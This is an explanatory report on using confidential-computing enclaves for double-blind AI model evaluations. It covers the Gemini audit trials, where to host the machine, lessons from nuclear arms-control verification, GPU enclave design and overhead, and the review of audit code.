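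For the AVERI trial, Google streamed the weights into a machine with a single H100. Google's model server ran Gemini there and communicated through a channel that connects programs on the same computer. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in and decrypted the answers that came out, and its staff graded them. The general design in *Double Blind Evals* instead sends the evaluator only aggregate scores. Full answers let a person judge whether a reply was really harmful, but they also let more information out of the enclave. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either trial.

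The technical report doesn't give Gemini's scores, the number of prompts or the running time, and neither do the announcements by Google and OpenMined. AVERI and MLCommons wrote about the trial separately. Without the scores, readers of the technical report can't tell whether Gemini did worse on the secret prompts than on published ones, which would be the most direct evidence that secrecy was worth the effort.

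The trial may also have revealed an upper limit on the size of Gemini's weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights take up less than that unless part of the model was held in the CPU's memory. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers can regard even the size of their weights as highly sensitive.

### Where the Gemini trials fell short of their own method

Trask and colleagues admit to three gaps. Each one is a departure from the method that they set out earlier in the same report.

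**Code that AVERI could not inspect.** The check on blacked-out code works only if the hidden parts are built from open-source functions. Gemini also relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them would have been too large an engineering job for the project. The secret prompts therefore passed through Google code that AVERI couldn't read. Attestation can show that nobody swapped this code, but not what the code does with a prompt.

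**Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds.** The method requires that anyone be able to rebuild each layer of software above the chip's firmware and get the same measurement. Google publishes the source code and expected measurements for the operating system inside the enclave, and someone outside the build process validates it. But every build uses a private signing key as an input, so an outsider without the key can't produce an identical copy or independently confirm that the measurement belongs to the published source.

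Under the method, each participant verifies the attestation itself rather than trusting a central service. In the trials, however, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was vouching for a machine in its own cloud.

How much these gaps matter depends on what the evaluator is worried about. The prompts never passed through Google's usual systems in readable form, so there was little risk that ordinary logging would capture them and someone would later train on the logs by mistake. But a developer determined to steal the prompts could hide the theft in code that nobody else may read, and the enclave would still run that code. AVERI's decision to go ahead anyway seems reasonable for a first trial with a cooperative developer, but an evaluator with a classified benchmark would have good reason to refuse.

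### From single trials to reusable tools

So far, each team has largely had to design its own procedure. *Cove*, another ICML 2026 paper, argues that this is wasteful because every new combination of parties, secrets and trust assumptions means establishing the chain of trust again. Its framework breaks an audit into separate computations, each with its own attestation, and lets the parties combine them in stages. One of its three example uses attaches proof of a model's tested capabilities to the model's later answers. The published demonstration covers another, a confidential benchmark, on Intel TDX machines rented through a company called Phala. The code is open source, so other teams could try it with different parties and tests.

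TikTok has released a tool with a narrower aim, which Sun and Choi present in *ManaTEE*. The owner loads a model into an enclave and agrees on a test script with an outside party. The enclave runs the script and signs the results together with fingerprints of the model and the script. This hides the model and prevents the owner from inventing a score, but the audit isn't double-blind because both sides know the script. The paper describes how the tool works but doesn't report an audit between two organizations.

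Shared tools like these could save engineering time. They would save less time on legal work and code review, which take up much of an enclave audit.

### People take longer than machines

Trask and colleagues concluded after the Gemini trials, as they had after the 2024 pilot, that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. The only timing behind this conclusion comes from the pilot, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-2 could answer the five questions almost instantly, so the 27 minutes of discussion were bound to take longer than the computation. A large benchmark on a large model might run for many hours, and the same discussion would then be a small part of the total.

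But 27 minutes is also far too low an estimate of the human work in a real audit. The code was simple, the assets were public and everyone was already on the call. With real secrets, lawyers have to write terms, security staff have to approve new software, and engineers have to read code that might leak something valuable. The computer can run overnight unattended, while this work needs people who have other things to do. The conclusion is probably right, though nobody has published the figures to prove it.

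Trask and colleagues hope to reduce this work to almost nothing. Their example is the browser's lock icon, which participants also used as a comparison in 2024. The comparison works for attestation, because a computer can check signatures and compare measurements without help, but it works less well for the code itself. A lock icon shows that a connection is encrypted, but a dishonest shop can have one too. Similarly, a computer can compare the enclave's software with an approved version, but somebody has to approve that version first. Evaluators could share that work by reusing a program that others have already examined, which is probably the best argument for tools like *Cove*.

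Flash Lite is the lightweight member of the Gemini 2.5 family, and no developer has reported an enclave audit of its most capable closed model. Such a model may need GPUs spread across several machines with encrypted connections between them, a setup that Trask and colleagues name as their next milestone. No evaluator has reported using an enclave to inspect the internals of a model whose weights were secret.

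Every trial so far has also been voluntary. Anthropic's staff and Google wanted the method to work, and they could answer questions or fix problems. A regulator using its legal powers might face a developer who wanted it to fail. In PySyft's procedure, the code runs only after both sides approve it. This protects developers from careless evaluators, but it would also let an uncooperative developer object to one line of code after another until the regulator ran out of time.

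## Choosing who hosts the machine

If an audit runs in the developer's own data centre, an uncooperative developer can stop it by turning the machine off instead of disputing the code line by line. Trask and colleagues call this the one special privilege of the party that launches and pays for the enclave, and say it otherwise matters little which party that is.

The owner of a data centre can do more than a customer who rents an enclave in it. *Mind the Gap*, by Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs its own services in enclaves, separates three roles. The operator launches and maintains the confidential virtual machine, the host manager runs the hypervisor underneath it, and the hardware provider owns the server and the data centre. In a commercial cloud, the customer is usually the operator and the cloud company fills the other two roles. In an AI developer's own data centre, the developer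 can fill all three.

Enclaves do not guarantee that a program keeps running, as *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes. Some systems cope by running copies on several machines, but in an audit each extra host adds a place where the weights could leak. Penalizing shutdowns is probably better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, points out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An audit contract could treat an unexplained shutdown the same way. It should also bar the host from seeing the scores until the audit ends, because otherwise the host could stop only the audits that are going badly.

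The host's other powers also put the enclave's secrets at risk. Even without opening the server, a host can attack through the hypervisor, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites work that extracted secrets from a confidential virtual machine this way. A host who opens the server can mount stronger attacks. Chip makers do not promise protection against active hardware tampering and leave physical security to the operator. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) broke current Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment that cost under $1,000. An enclave's protection against its host therefore depends partly on the host's good behavior, which is a problem when the host is the party the enclave should keep out.

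### Five places to put the machine

The secrets most at risk are those of the party that doesn't host the machine. A developer that hosts it and breaks the enclave gets the regulator's tests, while a regulator that does so gets the developer's weights. An outside host could get both but has less use for either.

| Host | Secret exposed if the enclave fails | Who can stall by stopping the machine | Cost |
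|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's data centre | The tests | The developer | Low, as the machines and weights are already there |
| The regulator's premises | The weights | The regulator | High, as the regulator must buy, secure and run the machines |
| A commercial cloud | Both, to the cloud company | The cloud company and whichever party holds the account | Low, as the parties rent only what they use |
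| A neutral third party | Both, to the third party | The third party | Moderate to high, as someone must fund and vet it |
| A jointly guarded site | Either, to whichever side gets past the other's guards | Either side | Highest, as both sides need guards and inspectors |

In all five arrangements, either side can also stall by withholding its data or its approval of the code.

**The developer's data centre** is the cheapest choice and the one most developers would prefer, but it gives the evaluator the least protection. The developer would have physical access to the tests, know when the audit was running and have staff who know the machines well.

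**Hosting on the regulator's premises** shifts the risk from the evaluator's prompts to the developer's weights. This is a more serious risk, because an evaluator can often write new prompts but a developer can't undo the theft of its weights. The regulator would also need machines large enough to run the model, and they might sit unused between audits. Pour Demain's trial used eight data-centre GPUs.

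**A commercial cloud** already has the hardware and the guards. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They reason that a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Customers also have a contract and can sue. A commercial cloud is probably the best default for a commercial audit, as long as the cloud company is disinterested.

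**A neutral third party** could be a university or an international body that doesn't develop models. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which the two sides agree on a neutral cluster and run their checks there, because zero-knowledge proofs would be too slow. A neutral host has less reason to cheat than a developer, but it may have weaker security than a large cloud company, and it would hold a collection of secrets that thieves and intelligence agencies would want.

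**A jointly guarded site** lets each side watch the other, so they don't need a host that both trust. It makes sense mainly between governments, or for a test so sensitive that the expense of guards is small compared with the harm from a leak.

### When the cloud belongs to one of the parties

In the Gemini trials, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. The weights stayed on Google's own infrastructure, as they do when customers use its API, so nearly all of the hosting risk was to the prompts. The trials were double-blind, but they didn't test whether a developer would send closed weights to a machine in a building that somebody else controls.

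Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude, so a user who thinks that unlikely can trust the enclave. This is fairly reassuring for an ordinary cloud customer, because Intel and Google have little reason to conspire against a company that rents a server to do its accounts.

The argument is weaker for AVERI or Singapore's institute, because the company whose product they were testing also ran the cloud and could in principle benefit from knowing the tests. The company might not have needed anyone else's help to learn them. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security status, without Intel's help. A host with such a key can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist and wait for the evaluator to send its prompts.

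The assumption could also become meaningless if an audit of Gemini relied on enclaves in Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, because Google would then be both the cloud company and the maker of those chips. Gloria Z notes that Google's private AI designs mention enclave support for TPUs.

Google's reputation was the evaluators' main protection, and in these trials it was probably enough. Someone at Google would have had to attack the company's own servers to steal prompts that MLCommons and Singapore could replace, and discovery would have embarrassed a business that sells confidential computing. But concern for reputation deters only people who expect to be caught, and a report signed with a stolen key looks genuine. The incentive to cheat would also be much stronger if the result decided whether a flagship model could go on sale.

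Google could fairly easily have given up one of its three roles, that of verifier. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the verifier can be Google's service, Intel's, or one the user builds. The security firm NCC Group (2025) tested Confidential Space, the service that hosted the Gemini trials, with both Google's and Intel's verifiers. With an independent verifier, Google would not have vouched for its own machine, but it would still have hosted it.

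Using another company's cloud would have done more. Anthropic and the UK institute ran the 2024 rehearsal on a third party's cloud, Microsoft's. Google's equivalent would be to load Gemini onto a competitor's servers. If Google declined, that would give evaluators some evidence of how far it trusts enclaves with its own secrets.

### How nuclear inspectors handle untrusted equipment

A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to show inspectors that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead without revealing its design. The usual method is to measure the object from behind an information barrier. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) defines the barrier as an electronic or software layer that hides the classified data and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

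Inspectors may worry that a barrier supplied by the host country will show a green light for anything, while the host may worry that one brought by the inspectors contains a hidden recorder. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains the arms-control terms for each side's check. In *authentication*, the inspectors check that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. In *certification*, the host checks that the equipment is safe and doesn't store or transmit secrets.

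The two checks conflict because a host who takes equipment apart to certify it can also tamper with it. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and stored it between visits.

Britain and Norway tried designing the equipment together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in which they swapped their real roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

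The two countries agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype. A detector recorded the gamma rays coming from the container, and a program compared them with the declared material. The device showed a green or a red light and then deleted the data. The designers used standard commercial parts in replaceable modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and take the removed one away for examination. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

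The host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, including the seals for doors and containers. To stop the host from swapping a seal unnoticed, the inspectors covered each one with their own mixture of glue and glitter, photographed the random pattern, and later compared that photograph with a new one. This worked well, although some seals peeled off the painted walls. The host also ran short of staff, so the inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

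Both teams finished with high confidence, although they had only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment. The barrier could also confirm only that the object contained the right material, not that it was a bomb of the declared type. An enclave audit has the same weakness if the developer loads a different model from the one it sells.

Joint approval can also cause friction. The UK government's arms control verification programme requires both sides to approve all equipment. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an account of two teams who disagreed over what joint approval meant. The inspectors didn't expect to justify their authentication work, while the hosts expected an equal say in it. The inspectors found the hosts' questions intrusive, and the hosts took the inspectors' refusals as a sign of insincerity.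 Before an audit, the evaluator and the developer should agree on who may examine the server and who may reject it.

An evaluator could borrow the swap from the British-Norwegian design. The host would provide several identical servers, and the evaluator would choose one for the audit and another to take apart. This might reveal an interposer, a small board that intercepts data travelling to and from memory, but not a flaw hidden inside a chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports that even in arms control, nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital circuits, and its researchers tested an analogue barrier instead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) tested key parts of an earlier proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in which inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead and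 learn nothing secret about its design. A language model can't avoid digital circuits, because it needs processors like NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

### Sites that both sides guard

Researchers studying how countries could verify an AI agreement have applied the idea of joint control to computing. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. The inspected country would send records of its AI work to the cluster, which would check them without showing them to the other side. Baker and colleagues list these clusters, along with tamper-proof enclosures for servers, among the things that still need to be built.

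*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that the two sides may not agree on any chip they both trust. It describes a device that sits on the cables into a data centre and computes hashes of the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later demand the matching data for checking at a separate, privacy-preserving facility. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any processor, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaking.

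A jointly guarded audit site could use the same method on its outgoing line. Each side would rely on its own electronics to check what left the building, and the developer could see that only the agreed results went out. If the developer must not see those results, it could check the size and timing of an encrypted message, but information could still be hidden in the contents. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave it to others to work out how to physically guard the data centre and the checking facility, which could cost much more.

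*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technical checks that don't exist yet. Ansari rates inspection as feasible today but labour-intensive, and recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it. This approach suits an audit lasting a few days. Both sides could inspect the server, seal it with their own marks, have guards watch it while it runs, and check the seals afterwards.

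Keeping the machine in a shared building still leaves countries dependent on the companies that make its chips, because guards can't protect against a hidden weakness introduced at the factory. Gloria Z thinks treaty members would probably refuse to rely only on chip makers based in one country.

### Checking where a machine stands

A party that sends its secrets to a remote machine needs to know that the machine is where the host says it is. Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software but gives no evidence of location, so a report from a server in somebody's basement can look the same as one from a guarded data centre.

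The simplest remedy is a list of approved processors. Every Intel server platform that supports these enclaves has an identifier, which appears in the certificate sent with its attestation. Google publishes a registry of the identifiers in its cloud, and Flashbots reports that a user can check one with a single web request. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes the procedure. The list also helps against an attacker who has extracted a key from their own server, because the certificate for that key contains the identifier of a machine not on Google's list.

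Google's registry covers only Google's own machines. Intel has drafted a general version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. An owner that sells or retires a server is expected to reset the machine's identity or revoke the statement. If it does neither, a stranger could end up with an approved machine.

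Another registry requires less trust in a single company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public list matching processors to the facilities where they run, according to zkVerify (2025), a member of the group. Several members must check and sign each entry, and nobody can change an entry alone.

Rezabek and colleagues link the enclave to its surroundings more tightly. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the host loaded at startup. The method works in four steps:

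1. The cloud company certifies the TPM, whose signing key works only if the host has started with approved software.
2. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation.
3. The distant party sends a new random number and asks for a signed report from both the enclave and the TPM.
4. It checks that the hash matches the key, that both reports include the new number and that their overlapping measurements agree.

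Someone could try to cheat by running the enclave on their own machine and forwarding reports from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) of a real cloud server, but the keys would not match. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's enclaves currently lack some of the measurements the prototype needs, and not every cloud company gives customers access to the TPM.

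A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is without a cloud company's signature. It sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes t seconds means the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts it within 150 km. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This check could show that a machine is in the right region, but not whose building it is in, and it still assumes that the chip's signing key hasn't been stolen.

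Cloud companies sometimes move a running virtual machine to another server, so its location can change after the verifier checks it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the verifier must then be told about the move or regularly request a new attestation. For an audit, forbidding such moves would be simpler.

The larger problem is that an evaluator who relies on a cloud company's list has to trust that company. In the Gemini trials, AVERI could have used Google's registry to confirm that the machine belonged to Google, but Google was the one company AVERI needed protection from. An evaluator in that position would do better with a narrower list. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors that the user knows are in physically secure places. The evaluator could visit the server before the audit, write down its identifiers,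 seal the case and then send the tests only to that machine.

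## Choosing hardware that can hold the model

The server used for an audit must be able to hold the model and protect prompts as they move between its chips, even if the building is guarded. A large model runs on several GPUs at once, so the enclave has to cover the main processor, every GPU and the links between them.

### How the processor and GPU are joined

The confidential virtual machine runs on an Intel or AMD processor and controls the GPU through NVIDIA's driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two work together:

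1. **Separate identities.** NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture and vouches for it with a certificate. Intel or AMD does the same for the processor, so an evaluator has to check reports from two chip makers.
2. **An encrypted link.** When the virtual machine starts, its driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They use it to make the keys that encrypt later traffic.
3. **A check of the GPU.** The GPU signs a report of its firmware and settings, and software in the virtual machine compares this with reference values from NVIDIA. The GPU accepts work only after passing the check.
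4. **Copies through a buffer.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies it from there and decrypts it in its own protected memory.

The host can read the bounce buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. The GPU also blocks the routes a host normally uses to read its memory, and reports only its general health to remote-management tools. NVIDIA disables the performance counters because they could reveal what the GPU is computing. A developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a host can't secretly use it during an audit.

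The H100 does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and a firewall keeps the host out. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explain that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe inside, because the company considers such attacks highly impractical.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

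NVIDIA publishes few technical details of this system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together how it works on an H100. They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, watched the closed parts from outside and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

Researchers tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host and trying to read all of the GPU's control registers, about 4 million locations. About 8% returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. No public document explains what those 1,042 registers do or why they have to stay readable.

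They then examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found weaknesses in five:

- **Commands to the GPU's controller.** The driver encrypts the commands but not their headers. A host can follow when the driver sends them, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some.
- **Transfers through the controller.** Larger transfers take longer, which can reveal their size.
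- **Error reports.** The host can see when the GPU logs a memory error. This happens rarely, so the risk is low.
- **Shared memory management.** Part of the command queue is unprotected. A host could try to redirect the GPU to false commands, although the GPU checks signatures and should reject them.
- **Memory wiping.** The host can watch the GPU erase its memory and can tamper with the signal that the job is finished.

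Gu and colleagues reported these findings to NVIDIA. They don't describe recovering any weights or user data this way. The sixth path is CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on its GPUs. It matters most to an audit because it carries the weights and prompts, but it is also the path outsiders know least about. Its code is closed, so Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetch encryption keys but could only reason about how it ought to use them.

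### How many GPUs a model needs

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs 1 trillion bytes, or about 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 H100s (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5).

The table repeats this calculation for other precisions and for two newer GPUs. For the B200, it uses the 183 GB found usable in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), and for the B300, the roughly 287 GB observed in *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026).

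| Bits per parameter | Weights of a trillion-parameter model | H100s needed | B200s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 3 | 2 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for each conversation so that they don't have to be recomputed for every new token. This memory grows with the length of the conversations and the number running at once. Confidential mode takes only about 0.7 GB of a B200's memory.

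These GPUs usually come in servers of eight. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB, enough for a trillion parameters at 8 bits with about 460 GB left over. Eight B300s could hold the same model at 16 bits, but with little room to spare. Thirteen H100s would need two servers, which are much harder to protect than one.

### Which systems protect several GPUs

Published accounts disagree on whether confidential mode works across several GPUs, mainly because the software changed while people were writing about it. Gu and colleagues described multi-GPU support as disabled in their 2025 preprint. In the 2026 version, they still tested only one GPU because their server couldn't support more, but they noted that newer software had added a multi-GPU mode.

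NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 also seem to conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur described up to eight Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) in one virtual machine, with encrypted links between them. But in release notes that month, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. The hardware supported multiple GPUs before the software did. A user later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked together with a newer driver.

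NVIDIA's current *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and NVIDIA's current *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 of the same software add the B300.

| System | Several GPUs in one enclave? | Are the links between GPUs encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 server | Yes, all eight together | No |
| B200 or B300 server | Yes, up to eight | Yes |
| Several servers joined by a network | Not among the listed configurations | Software would have to encrypt the traffic |
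| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | Advertised for 72 GPUs | Advertised |

**H100 and H200 servers** use a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs. NVIDIA left out that encryption to improve performance. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results computed from the weights and prompts, so a host who managed to tap those links could read them. Pour Demain's trial used eight H200s, so its GPUs presumably exchanged data in plain text. That did no harm because the model was public, but the same setup would be a poor choice for secret weights on a machine in someone else's building.

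**B200 and B300 servers** close this gap but leave a smaller one. The GPUs communicate through switches, which the host sets up with a program called Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang found that the virtual machine can check that the connections are healthy, but attestation covers neither Fabric Manager nor the routes it programs. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but the evaluator still relies on host software that it can't verify. Yin and Wang ran computations on two connected B300s, but a software fault stopped them from testing all eight.

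An auditor will usually have to rent a whole server. NVIDIA's container software requires every GPU on the machine to be in confidential mode and, for multi-GPU work, to belong to the same virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* also rules out dividing one GPU among several users. Renting the whole server costs more but keeps other users' programs off the audit machine.

**Several servers** are harder to combine. GPUs in different machines normally send data straight to the network card, but confidential mode blocks this. Data must instead pass through the processor and its bounce buffer at both ends. Asad and Grunseid describe this route but do not measure how much it slows a model.

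**Rack-scale systems** could avoid the problem by connecting far more GPUs directly. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as a single protected domain. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises confidential computing on an earlier rack, the GB300 NVL72. Neither rack is on NVIDIA's list of supported platforms or in the version 1.1.0 notes. An evaluator should ask to see a working attestation from the whole rack before planning an audit that depends on such a system.

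Developers have fewer options outside NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's enclave system the first commercial one for GPUs and cite research designs for two other kinds of AI chip. No published audit has used an enclave on Google's TPUs. A developer that runs its model on other chips may have to adapt it to run on NVIDIA's for the audit.

### How much speed the protection costs

The claim that confidential mode adds less than 5% overhead comes mainly from the 2023 NVIDIA blog post that *Double Blind Evals* cites and from *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study of the H100's generation of GPUs. Phala, a company that sells enclave hosting, summarized the study in *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) and reported the overhead as below 5% for most typical queries. Phala's current page for the study gives the figure as under 7%.

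For a long time there was little else to cite. When Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, looked for public measurements, they found almost nothing beyond single GPUs of that generation. Newer results vary much more:

| Measured by | Hardware | Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Blackwell GPUs | Its own inference benchmark | 2% at best |
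| Yin and Wang | B300 | Requests arriving slowly | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | A busy server with default settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, long answers, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, short answers | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Small model, unpatched software | 34–39% |
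| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training at 16 bits | 10–13% |

Every figure in the table comes from a company with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. The large losses are probably more trustworthy than the small ones, since these companies had little reason to exaggerate losses. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, so small differences between their figures mean little.

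Both teams found that the GPU computes at almost full speed, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the bulk of a model's arithmetic, at 99.8% of its normal rate. The delay comes from moving data and instructions. Yin and Wang estimate that each small copy into the GPU takes about 330 microseconds to set up, and copies that would normally overlap have to wait for one another. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start work on the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Replaying a recorded sequence of instructions avoids most of this delay, which is why Pour Demain's trial slowed so much with the recording turned off.

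Much of the loss is therefore avoidable. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, changing a single setting recovered 57% of the loss. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8 by reorganizing how the weights were copied. Encrypting the links between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove, but the slowdown can be small if the GPUs don't exchange much data.

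An evaluator can use these results to predict the overhead of a particular test. When a model is spread over several GPUs, the overhead is higher for multiple-choice questions, which have a long prompt and a one-letter answer, than for long written answers. Fine-tuning the model to see whether its safety training can be undone will probably have about the same overhead as other training.

For most audits, the speed lost to enclave protection should not decide the choice of hardware. A test that takes 10 hours without protection would take about 10.3 hours with a 3% loss of speed and 16.4 hours with a 39% loss. That difference would matter to a company serving millions of customers, but an evaluator can usually wait the extra hours.

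### When the model has to shrink to fit

A developer can make a model fit by quantizing it, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits to store, as the Cambridge team did with Llama. An audit of the quantized copy applies to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Quantizing a model weakens an audit when it is done only for the audit, but some developers release or serve their models already quantized. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, for example, compares hardware running a trillion-parameter model at about 4 bits per parameter, or roughly 500 GB. If customers use the 4-bit version, the evaluator should test that version, because a 16-bit audit would be less faithful to what they use.

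Rounding might damage a dangerous skill, so that the audit understates what the full model can do. It might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which would make the full model look less safe than it is. The 7.5-point gap between the compressed and uncompressed Llama models on academic questions came partly from different settings, but a gap of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a safety threshold.

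Other ways of saving memory have similar effects. Limiting conversation length rules out long tasks, where an autonomous model may be most dangerous. Testing a smaller model from the same family provides little evidence about the largest one.

If the deployed version doesn't fit, a larger server is the best answer. Keeping some of the weights in the processor's encrypted memory and sending them to the GPUs as needed may be an acceptable alternative. It is slower, but the evaluator would still be testing the deployed weights. Asad and Grunseid advise companies against this because the encrypted path carries only about 10 GB per second to each GPU. If eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory between them, had to run a model with 1,000 GB of weights, each GPU would have to fetch at least 45 GB per step, which takes about 4.5 seconds. At one token per step, a batch of 100-token answers would take around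 eight minutes. That would be far too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for an audit.

If only a quantized copy of the model will fit in the enclave, the developer and evaluator can run the copy and the original on public questions outside it and publish the differences. Close agreement would be reassuring, though it wouldn't show that the two also agree on the secret tests. The evaluator would still need proof that the copy came from the deployed model, and the audit report should state the precision tested.

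## Agreeing on the audit code and on what may leave the enclave

Once a suitable server is in place, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on the program it will run. The enclave will run that program as written even if the program leaks secrets, for example by copying each prompt into a log file that the developer can read.

The surrounding software can also undo the protection. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote login service left on in an enclave, which would let an administrator change the code after the chip had signed its fingerprint. They therefore want an operating system with no remote login, keyboard, mouse or screen, and applications that can send out little or nothing.

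Someone has to read the code to find such problems, and even careful readers miss some. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) gives security proofs for an enclave that relays prompts to AI models. The proofs cover the path the data takes, but not whether the source code does what its developers say it does. Code review can reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

### From mock assets to shutdown

The 2024 rehearsal and the Gemini trials followed the PySyft procedure, which starts with mock assets, moves through submission, review and approval by both sides, and ends with execution and shutdown. Several of these steps affect what can leak. For example, a mock model with the same number of layers as the real one reveals that number. The two sides can skip the mocks if they both use a standard interface for language models.

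The rules submitted with the code limit what it can use and release. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes input policies, which can restrict the code to particular assets, and output policies, which control what comes back. The submission also names whether one side or both will receive the result. After the run, the enclave deletes whatever remains. Schnabl and colleagues likewise start every session in a fresh enclave with blank memory, so nothing from one session's prompts carries over to the next.

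Reviewers have to check log files, error messages and temporary files as well as network connections, because all of them can carry data out. Outside packages make the review harder, because a ten-line script can import many thousands of lines that neither side wrote. In the 2024 rehearsal, Trask and colleagues let the researcher import any Python package.

Approving a program also does not contain it once it starts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code inside its own server process without proper isolation and did not check that code for dangerous operations. One mistake by a reviewer could have exposed the whole server. The Gemini trials used a later version, 0.10.

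### When the code is secret too

Both sides may have code they don't want to show, but a reviewer can't responsibly approve a program they can't read.

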